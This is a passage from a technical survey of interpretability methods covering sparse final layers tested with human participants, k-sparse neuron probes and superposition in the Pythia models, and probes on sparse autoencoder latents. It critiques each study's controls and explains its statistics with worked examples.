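People would score 63% if they knew the answer 45% of the time and guessed the rest. The score for the dense layer corresponds to knowing the answer 3% of the time. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, praised the design for keeping people's prior knowledge out of the results, but called the results a first step. He argued that if we really understood the model, we should score at least 95%.

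The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of sparse weights themselves. Five random features are a reasonable sample of the sparse layer's 39, but they may represent a dense layer poorly when hundreds of its features are above the 5% cut-off. Showing people the features with the dense layer's five largest weights would have been a stricter test. The sparse layer might still have done better, since its top ten features reach 46% accuracy, against only 29% for the top ten of the robust dense layer.

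The result also applies only to the robust network. Wong and colleagues chose it because synthetic images for standard networks are often hard to interpret. People might therefore do worse on the standard ResNet-50, which is more accurate.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of the number of weights separately from that of how hard the features are to read. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people saw linear models that predict apartment prices from features with plain names, such as the number of bathrooms. The models used two or eight features, and participants either saw the weights or did not. All participants saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them.

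People who saw two weights predicted the model's output best. In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights did worse than everyone else, including those who saw none. This is good evidence that a short list of weights helps in itself, at least for people without training.

Seeing the weights did not help people use the model well. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, both models predicted far too high a price because they added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause. In their fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when they added a note that the apartment was unusual. Visible weights may therefore be more useful to someone who already knows which case to investigate.

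### Finding spurious features

Wong and colleagues used the sparse layers to look for such cases. Toxic-BERT is a comment classifier known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and other identity groups as signs of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT is a version trained to avoid this. For each feature, they listed the words that most affect its activation. Identity words made up 27% of the words listed for the features that indicate toxicity in Toxic-BERT's sparse layer, but only 7.5% for the top ten features of its dense layer, which has the same bias.

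In Debiased-BERT's sparse layer, identity words made up 43% of the words for features that count against toxicity, so the training seemed to have reversed the bias. To check, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of the altered comments as non-toxic. The original dense model classified 62.2% of them as non-toxic, so it seems to have the same problem.

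These percentages don't measure the size of the effect very well. The three examples in the paper had toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, so a small shift was enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. The paper doesn't report how often adding a neutral word changes the classification, and the dense model may already have misclassified some of the comments.

For images, workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activate the same feature. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer. Both layers use the same 2,048 features, and each task involved only one, so the sparse layer's shorter list could not have made the task easier. The elastic net apparently favours features that people can describe. However, the dense layer's features may have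 included more minor ones, because a feature again needed only a weight above 5% of the largest to be included.

Wong and colleagues then edited photographs to add patterns that workers had judged to be part of the surroundings. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The same edits caused errors in the dense model only in some cases.

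### Explaining individual errors

When the model picks the wrong class, a feature's contribution to the mistake is

activation × (weight for the predicted class − weight for the true class)

If a feature has an activation of 2 and weights of 0.5 for the wrong class and −0.1 for the true class, it adds 1.2 to the wrong class's lead. If that lead were 0.9, setting the feature to zero would put the true class ahead. For the robust network, zeroing one feature corrected 5,673 mistakes, which is 26% of the total according to the paper's appendix, though in the main text the share is given as over 30%.

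Workers then saw 1,330 of these images without labels. In 70.7% of cases, they judged that the feature behind the mistake matched the image, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. They also preferred the feature behind the mistake to the true class's top feature in 60.1% of cases, so people can make sense of many of these mistakes.

But a random feature is a weak control. The feature behind the mistake must be active on the image, while most random features probably are not. A better control would be a feature that is equally active but barely affects the decision, because it would test whether people recognise the cause of the mistake or just something in the picture.

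### The sparse layer is a new model

A finding about the sparse layer may not hold for the original network. With accuracies of 74.0% and 72.2%, the two ImageNet models could disagree on anywhere from about 2% to 54% of images. The disagreement is probably near the low end because the models share their features, but similar accuracy doesn't establish that. Researchers therefore have to check each finding on the original model, as Wong and colleagues did with "christianity".

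Some later methods change the network's features, so they no longer explain the original network. *Take 5* (2023) fits a sparse layer with the same software and then fine-tunes the features to suit that layer. According to *QPM* (2025), if features are learned under a limit on how many each class may use, some can end up detecting only one class. It therefore also limits the total number of features, so that classes have to share them. *CHiQPM* (2025) extends this approach and reports results on ImageNet.

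A short list of features is also hard to understand if the features themselves are hard to interpret. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) asked workers whether automatically generated descriptions fitted the features in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. Workers agreed in 65.2% of ratings, compared with 76.4% for units trained to match a named concept. Poor descriptions may explain some of the disagreement, but a feature that responds to several different things has no accurate short description.

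### Human tests from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of dense and sparse layers with human participants. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) comes closest. It studies concept bottleneck models, which score an image for named concepts, such as "black wings", and then classify it with a linear layer on those scores. Sparsity in this study refers to how few concepts are active on each image.

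A sparse explanation can be wrong. One model identified bird species from photographs with 76.6% accuracy while 84% of its concepts were inactive, but only 15% of its active concepts were present in the photographs, according to human annotations. Another model had 69.6% accuracy, but 53% of its active concepts were present.

Fifty people each looked at the active concepts for 30 images and rated how likely the model was to be right. Each method's average rating correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of active concepts that were really present, but only moderately with sparsity. Sparsity had no additional effect once Panousis and Marcos controlled for Clarity, but Clarity is a combined score that includes sparsity, so this doesn't show that sparsity is irrelevant. The ratings measure how much people trusted each model, not how often they judged it correctly.

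An earlier study, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), suggests that the exact number of concepts matters little for prediction. People shown 8, 16 or 32 concepts predicted the model's output with 64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6% accuracy, respectively, although they were worse at recognising the concepts when shown more. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes its limits on explanation length from that study.

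Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *ConSim* (2025) does this to compare explanations on a large scale, but describes it as an approximation that does not replace human studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations, presumably by classifying the text themselves. To prevent this, one of its prompts tells the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagrees. Wong and colleagues' workers could not bypass the explanations this way because they didn't know which class the model was looking for.

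## Probes limited to k neurons in the Pythia language models

With an L1 or elastic-net penalty, researchers choose λ and find out afterwards how many neurons the probe uses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set a maximum in advance. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, so a 1-sparse probe compares one neuron's activation with a threshold.

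"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) applies these probes to seven Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order. The paper covers over 100 features, meaning properties of the input that most people would recognise, in ten categories that include parts of speech, programming languages, LaTeX markup and the occupations of named people. For each feature and layer, Gurnee et al. trained probes with values of k from 256 down to 1.

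Most of these features are absent from most examples, so a probe that always answers "no" can have high accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of the positive examples that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a fifth of the examples are positive, always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

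### Choosing the neurons

A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which make over 700 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues describe several ways to avoid trying them all:

- *Mean difference* takes the top k neurons in the Probeless ranking, which goes by the gap between class means.
- *L1 weights* come from a probe trained on many neurons with an L1 penalty. The k neurons with the largest absolute weights are the selection.
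- *Adaptive thresholding* trains an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats with a smaller k each time.
- *Optimal sparse probing* looks for the best set of k neurons jointly. It computes a bound on how well any set could do and tightens the bound until it meets the best set found so far, which proves that no other set is better.

They also tried two scores that, like the mean difference, treat each neuron separately. One is the mutual information between the neuron and the label, and the other is the F-statistic, which compares variation between classes with variation within them.

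Whatever the selection method, they then train a new logistic probe on the chosen neurons alone, because the old weights would be wrong for the smaller set. In the earlier example of two near-duplicate neurons, ridge with λ = 0.1 gave weights of 0.46 and 0.30. Without the second neuron, the best weight for the first with the same λ is 0.80/1.1, or about 0.73.

The table gives F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and features, for the best layer in each case. The last column gives the running time in seconds.

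| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

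Ranking neurons by mean difference works as well as any other method at k = 1 but falls behind as k grows, as one would expect of a ranking that places near-duplicates next to each other. L1 weights depend on what the other neurons contribute, which helps at k = 8 but not at k = 1, where only a neuron's individual performance matters.

L1 beats a provably optimal method at k = 8, but the proof concerns loss on the training data, not F1 on new data. That loss includes an L2 penalty, which often has to be strong for the search to finish. Gurnee and colleagues also stopped the search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached. The search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, while the other methods had 1,024 candidates. That filter would probably discard a noise-cancelling neuron. The method does reduce the risk of mistaking a good classifier for a good ranking, but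 its guarantee applies only to the 50 neurons selected by a much cruder ranking. The comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding, which produced the results for k up to 256.

The scores for random neurons are surprisingly high, partly because the table uses the best layer, which for a large model is the best of 32. If the random neurons also came from the filtered 1,024, they were not a random sample of all neurons. Either way, an F1 of 0.75 with eight neurons is hardly evidence that a feature is located in those eight.

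### Why look for sparsity in these neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" more narrowly than most probing papers do. Each transformer layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their results to it. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to write back to the stream. The neurons are the outputs of the nonlinear function.

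That function ties the computation to particular coordinates, because rotating the coordinates before applying it and back afterwards changes the result. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Two features that share a neuron also interfere with each other when the function is applied, so training may favour giving features their own neurons. Interpretability researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis.

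No activation function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one by one. If we rotated the stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model should behave the same. Apart from some quirks of the optimiser, nothing in training favours features that line up with single coordinates. A sparse probe depends on the choice of axes, just as an L1 penalty does, and the residual stream's axes are close to arbitrary. If a sparse probe fails there, the feature may still lie along a single direction that a dense probe would easily detect.

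Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the neuron basis is meaningful in the early layers of Pythia 1B. They trained 1-sparse probes for two-word phrases on the 50 best neurons and on the 50 best coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The probes on neurons predicted better, which shows that the neuron axes are better than random ones, but not that each neuron has a single meaning.

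A test that intervenes on the model gives a similar result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that preserves Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit of that kind is fixed at its average. They needed about 100 times fewer feed-forward neurons than coordinates of the feed-forward output, which goes straight into the residual stream. With a better way of scoring the units, about 200 neurons were enough for almost the full effect. They suggest that the privileged basis is the reason.

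### "Social security" and superposition

Pythia processes "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something different from its parts, so a model would benefit from detecting it. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such phrases, using activations at the last token of text snippets. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word.

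For every phrase, many neurons separated the examples almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to "prime factors", but on a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 activations would conclude that the neuron responds to German.

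Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" and mostly ignore the two words when they occur apart. Each neuron also responds to other phrases, some of them more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 1, while every other phrase gives one neuron 1.5 and the other two nothing. No single neuron can pick out "social security", but the sum can, because it is 3 for that phrase and 1.5 for the others.

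Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. An appendix shows how this can work by placing n features at equal angles around a circle in two dimensions. With five features, each vector can have a squared length of 1.45. A feature's reading is the dot product of its vector with the activation vector, minus 0.45, with negative results replaced by zero. If just one feature is present, its own reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The dot product for each of its two neighbours is 1.45 × cos 72° = 0.45, so their readings are 0. The dot products for the other two are negative, so their readings are also 0. Two dimensions can therefore store five features without error when only one is present at a time.

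This fails if two non-neighbouring features occur together. Both readings are then zero, and the absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.45. Superposition therefore causes the fewest errors for features that never occur together. Two-word phrases are an ideal case, because only one of them can end at a given token.

The construction needs large weights and negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's layers. They call this evidence suggestive because the combination could have other causes, and because the construction strictly describes storage in the residual stream, not computation in neurons.

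Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A layer could have no more features than neurons but represent them along rotated directions, so that every neuron responds to several. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three such cases. To rule it out, Gurnee and colleagues argue that models have more features than neurons. For example, GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons, which number roughly 5 million. The general argument is persuasive, but nobody has counted the features in a Pythia layer, and 21 phrases are far fewer than the layer's neurons.

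Some early neurons are more selective. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the lower half of several models and found that, in the largest model, a substantial proportion of neurons had at least 95% of their activations on one to five tokens.

### A neuron for French

If superposition causes interference, a model might have whole neurons dedicated to features that matter all the time. Gurnee and colleagues guessed that the most likely candidates were properties of a whole text, such as its language. They averaged each neuron's activations over a text and trained 1-sparse probes on the averages. They found single neurons that are active almost only in one kind of text, such as French, Go code or US patents. They call these context neurons and found most of them in the middle layers.

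A neuron's average activation can't show whether it responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" also records activations token by token. One neuron in Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use that word.

They then fixed a French neuron at zero for every token and measured how well the model predicted the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while other languages were almost unaffected. This is much better evidence that the model uses the neuron than the probe's score is. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, fixing one neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has 43 times as many neurons and may well use more of them to represent the language, so the small effect doesn't mean that knowing the language matters less to a large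 model.

Even these neurons don't fit their labels exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. The language texts all come from the European Parliament, so a probe might partly detect a style or topic. Gurnee and colleagues say that each neuron seems to respond to one feature, but that this would be extremely difficult to prove because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

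A high score at k = 1 is a poor guide to whether the model uses a neuron. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) trained a 1-sparse probe on each neuron of the smallest Pythia model to tell German from English, and repeated this at many points during the model's training. They found 229 neurons that reached an F1 above 0.85 at some point. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average value on English text. For most neurons, this had no noticeable effect on the loss. The exception was neuron 669 in layer 3, where it raised the loss on German by more than 10% in the finished model.

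The German neuron had an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved copy of the model. Holding its activation constant raised the loss by 0.4% at the 20th copy and by over 10% at the 100th. The neuron's effect on the loss grew about 25-fold while the probe's score had little room to rise. Quirke and colleagues traced part of that growth to neurons in later layers that continue common German word sequences and gradually came to depend on the German neuron.

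### Reading F1 as a function of k

Since each feature has a series of probes, one can plot F1 against k. If F1 is already high at k = 1 and hardly rises, a single neuron tracks the feature closely. If it rises steeply and levels off at k = 5, a handful of neurons predict the feature about as well as the whole layer does. If it keeps rising into the hundreds, the feature is spread across many neurons, or the probe is combining many neurons that each correlate weakly with it. Some rise is normal. In the table of selection methods, going from one random neuron to eight added 0.18 to F1.

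Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for false statements. Sparse probes did badly, and performance kept improving until k reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90% in the best layer. The researchers think the probe picked up signs of an unexpected completion rather than a representation of falsehood.

A low F1 at k = 1 and a high one at k = 5 is consistent with superposition, in which several polysemantic neurons jointly identify the feature, but also with a feature made up of narrower ones that each have their own neuron. Suppose a layer has no neuron for athletes in general, but has five neurons that each perfectly identify the athletes in one sport. If each sport accounts for a fifth of the athletes, the best single neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so F1 at k = 1 is 0.33. At k = 5, F1 is 1, although none of the neurons is polysemantic.

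One can detect this case by checking which neurons are active together. An athlete activates one of the sport neurons, whereas "social security" activates all three of its neurons. But a feature can also be a conjunction, such as Gurnee and colleagues' example of a living female footballer, which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football. All three would be active at once, just as in superposition. To tell a conjunction from superposition, one would have to look at what else activates each neuron and judge whether those things are related.

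High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents something narrower than the label, as with the sport neurons. Low precision with high recall suggests something broader, or a polysemantic neuron, and all the neurons for two-word phrases were of this kind. In the largest Pythia model, a neuron that the probe picked for passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions, and a neuron picked for verbs in general responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Both neurons represent the model's own categories, which differ from those of standard grammar.

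F1 at k = 1 need not rise as models grow. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons in larger models, but parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. F1 could even fall when a model's representation becomes more detailed. For example, a large model might replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. The best single neuron would then detect only some of the words in capitals.

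### Can such a small probe construct its own answer?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have minimal capacity, which mitigates Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe learns the task by itself. A probe with k fixed neurons can fit arbitrary labels for at most k + 1 examples in general position. But the procedure uses the labels to choose those neurons from thousands, which adds capacity.

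Cover's theorem limits how much searching the whole layer for neurons can raise a sparse probe's capacity, meaning the largest number of examples for which it can fit every possible labelling. A threshold on one neuron can produce at most 2n labellings of n examples, so 16,384 neurons can produce at most 32,768 × n. There are 2^n possible labellings. The limit is above 2^n at n = 19 (622,592 compared with 524,288) but below it at n = 20. Searching the whole layer therefore raises the capacity of a 1-sparse probe from 2 examples to at most 19. For k = 8, the same calculation gives a rise from 9 to a limit of about 140. A probe on all 16,384 neurons could fit every labelling of 16,385 examples.

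So the search multiplies the capacity by up to ten or fifteen, which is still tiny compared with the 10,000 snippets for each two-word phrase. Testing on held-out data also removes most of the accuracy that the search can gain by fitting noise. If 1,000 texts had coin-flip labels, the best of 16,384 unrelated neurons would correctly classify roughly 55% of the training texts by luck, and 50% of new ones. The claim therefore holds up well as a defence against large lookup tables.

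Even a probe limited to k neurons may succeed by using a small lookup table. For example, a single neuron that detects the word "to" can predict the label "to". One could measure this effect with a control task, as long as one repeats the whole search for neurons, not only the final fit, with the random labels.

The living female footballer example is a harder case for the claim. If each of the three neurons is 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise, a 3-sparse probe can add them up and output "yes" when the total is above 2.5. The probe then computes the conjunction itself, which the network may never do. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about linear probes in an appendix, where a probe that adds a direction for red to one for triangles seems to detect a "red triangle" feature. A low k limits how much a probe can construct but doesn't rule it out, and k = 1 is the safest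 case.

Large pools of candidate units also make a probe's score harder to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained probes on five units selected from dictionaries that re-express a model's activations using thousands of units. Probes on dictionaries with some weights left at random values scored only 3–8% lower than probes on fully trained ones. The activations still came from a trained model, so the information was real, but a good score from five selected units was weak evidence that the units themselves had learned anything.

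### Redundant neurons

Like a lasso probe, a k-sparse probe can leave out important neurons that duplicate the selected ones. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this and recommend the same remedy, removing the selected neurons and probing again. Redundancy also affects their ablations. They found neurons that track a person's gender, occupation, or whether the person is alive, but removing any one of them barely changed the model's answers about these facts. Either other neurons compensated, or the model had already computed the fact before these neurons responded to it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the previous token, and raises the same difficulty for ablation studies.

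In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy within a group of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. After the word "an", these neurons make the model more likely to predict words that begin with a vowel. The experimenters switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, then removed every possible combination of neurons in the group. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical to the original ones.

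| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons ruins the predictions, even though testing them one at a time would suggest that none matters. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues found that their groups, of up to 128 neurons, could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They caution that their method surely missed some groups.

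### Negative examples and rare features

The choice of negative examples, which lack the feature, also affects what a probe finds. If the aim is to find a neuron for politicians but every example is a person's name, a neuron for politics in general will classify the examples just as well. A neuron for people will classify them equally well if the negative examples are random words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend negative examples that separate the feature from others that tend to accompany it, which requires guessing those other features in advance.

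Their own results show how hard this is. The probes for two-word phrases only had to distinguish a phrase such as "social security" from its words occurring apart, so they could still select a neuron that also responds to something unrelated. The neurons they found for types of athlete responded to any word about the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

When a feature is rare, a neuron can have high precision on a test set but low precision in ordinary text, even if the negative examples are a fair sample of that text. A neuron in one of the models detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. Most of the other tokens were in section titles. Suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a paper's title, and that a neuron responds to all of these and to 0.15% of other tokens. In a test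 set with three negative examples for each positive one, its precision is 99.6%. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it responds to all 1,000 title tokens and to about 1,500 others, so its precision is 40%.

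## L1 probes on sparse autoencoder latents

The Pythia neurons that predict two-word phrases also respond to a wide range of unrelated text, so a probe that uses only a few neurons can be accurate but hard to interpret. Researchers can instead probe the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few active units, called latents, from a large learned set. If each latent stood for one recognisable concept, a sparse probe on latents could be both accurate and easy to interpret.

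### From activations to latents

An SAE's encoder computes the latents' activations, f, from the layer's activation vector, h. Its decoder then rebuilds h from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. Each latent's column in W_dec is called its decoder direction. If latent 3 has an activation of 2, latent 8 has 0.5 and the rest have 0, then ĥ is 2 × direction 3 + 0.5 × direction 8 + b_dec. Most SAEs have several times as many latents as the layer has neurons, which leaves room for features in superposition. Training needs no labels and minimises the reconstruction error, |h − ĥ|², while keeping most of f at zero. The original design adds an L1 penalty, λ × the sum of f, to the reconstruction error. Later designs keep only the largest activations (TopK) or set those below a learned threshold to zero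 (JumpReLU).

An SAE is sparse in that few latents are active on any one input, while a probe is sparse if few latents have non-zero weights. An L1 penalty can produce either kind of sparsity, but it applies to activations in SAE training and to weights in probe training. Neither kind guarantees the other. For example, if an SAE has one latent for each of 3,000 nouns, a single word activates at most one of them, but a probe for nouns needs non-zero weights on all 3,000.

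The encoder computes the latents from h, so they can't contain information that h lacks, and an imperfect SAE loses some. If a probe on the latents does better than one on h, the property must be easier to learn from the latents. By Ng's theorem, this should happen when a few latents are enough to predict the property, and the advantage should be largest when labels are scarce.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

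Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spam detection to the sport an athlete plays. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and stored the activations of layer 20 at the last token. Their SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. They built each SAE probe as follows:

1. Compute each latent's mean activation on the training texts with label 1 and on those with label 0.
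2. Keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two means, where k is 16 or 128.
3. Train an L1 logistic regression on those latents, choosing the penalty strength from ten values by validation.

Step 2 is the Probeless ranking applied to latents. It discards at least 99% of the latents before the L1 penalty has any effect, so most of the sparsity comes from the selection. The selection would miss a latent that only cancels noise, and it favours latents with large activations because it doesn't standardise the activations.

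The five competing methods, which used the raw activations, were L2 logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. L2 logistic regression was most often the best of these. Kantamneni and colleagues scored every method by AUC, also called AUROC.

A readable probe loses more accuracy on some properties than on others. For texts containing "living room", the best single latent had an AUC of 0.999, against 1.000 for L2 logistic regression on the raw activations. For headlines published during Donald Trump's presidency, the best latent reached only 0.812, against 0.987 for the L2 probe. On almost every dataset, the SAE probes kept improving as k grew to 512, usually smoothly. Most of these properties are evidently spread over more than a handful of latents, so they do not meet the condition that Ng's theorem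 needs.

### Do SAE probes help someone who already has other methods?

A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will make SAEs look good partly by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on the test set. They did this first with the five ordinary methods alone, then with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

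Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test AUC. Suppose the best ordinary method has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner would pick the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC and lose 0.02 in test AUC.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will score best on validation by chance. But SAE probes also did worse on average than L2 logistic regression in a direct comparison.

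They then made the task harder in three ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels. This corrupts the validation labels too, so here they compared one SAE probe directly with L2 logistic regression.

SAE probes gave no average improvement under any of these conditions. The scarce-data result counts most against them, because that is where they should have had their largest advantage. With very few examples, many methods reach a perfect validation score, and the procedure breaks ties in favour of the SAE probe. At the smallest sizes, the procedure is therefore close to a direct comparison between SAE probes and the other methods, and it still showed no gain. SAE probes gave no average improvement in Llama-3.1-8B either, although they did better there on a few individual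 datasets.

Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's maximum activation over the whole text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a stronger baseline, a probe on the raw activations that learns which tokens to attend to. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the changes involve only a few datasets. The comparison still shows how much an apparent advantage can depend on a weak baseline.

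### Two changes at once

The main comparison changes both the penalty and the basis, since the SAE probe puts an L1 penalty on selected latents and the main baseline puts an L2 penalty on raw activations. The comparison can still identify the better classifier, but it can't show why the SAE probes lost. The SAE may have discarded information, the selection may have dropped useful latents, or the L1 penalty may suit these properties badly.

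Three more probes would help separate these explanations. An L2 probe on the reconstruction ĥ would show how much linearly readable information survives the SAE. An L2 probe on all the latents would change the basis but keep the penalty. An L1 probe on all the latents, without the selection by mean difference, would show how much the selection reduces the probe's performance. An L1 probe on the raw activations would be less informative, since the residual stream's coordinates are close to arbitrary.

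Some studies are more favourable to SAEs. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that probes on the full set of latents beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. The SAE probes pooled the latents over many tokens and reduced each to on or off, while the ordinary probes used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the latents to on or off in their own pooled probes, performance fell.

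### French living rooms

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often did worse than L2 logistic regression on new kinds of text, where a probe on meaningful concepts should also have an advantage. They trained probes on eight ordinary datasets and tested them on 300 altered examples of each. Three of the test sets were in another language, three changed the names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard language tests.

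One possible cause is that the probes relied on latents that only happened to predict the label in the training data. For three datasets with poor results, the team took the eight latents with the largest mean difference. One language model described each latent from texts that activate it, and a second, o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The team then dropped the least relevant latents and retrained the probes.

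Pruning the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering dataset. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by altering the text. On the third dataset, where the task is to tell whether a historical figure was a politician, pruning almost certainly lowered the AUC by 0.077. The word "increases" in the main text appears to be a slip for "decreases", because the conclusion drawn there is that this task needs all eight latents. Pruning also failed on this dataset according to the appendix and the caption of its plot.

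o1's rankings also only weakly predicted which latents would generalise. For "living room", the latent it ranked last, described as laboratory equipment and materials, had the highest AUC on the altered data. The rank correlation between o1's ranking and AUC on the altered data is only 0.17 across all eight latents, though it rises to 0.75 without that latent.

A more basic problem is that the top-ranked latent is narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". It classified English texts almost perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French texts. The team translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The latent mostly detects English words rather than the concept in its description. Pruning can't fix this, because the latent is still relevant.

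### What readable latents reveal about a dataset

Readable latents are more useful for finding faults in the data. A single latent, described as mathematical and programming notation, classified four datasets, three of them sets of news articles, with an AUC of at least 0.988. Kantamneni and colleagues list this latent as separating texts by length, so probes on these datasets can score well without recognising the topic. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 by responding mostly to punctuation, because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

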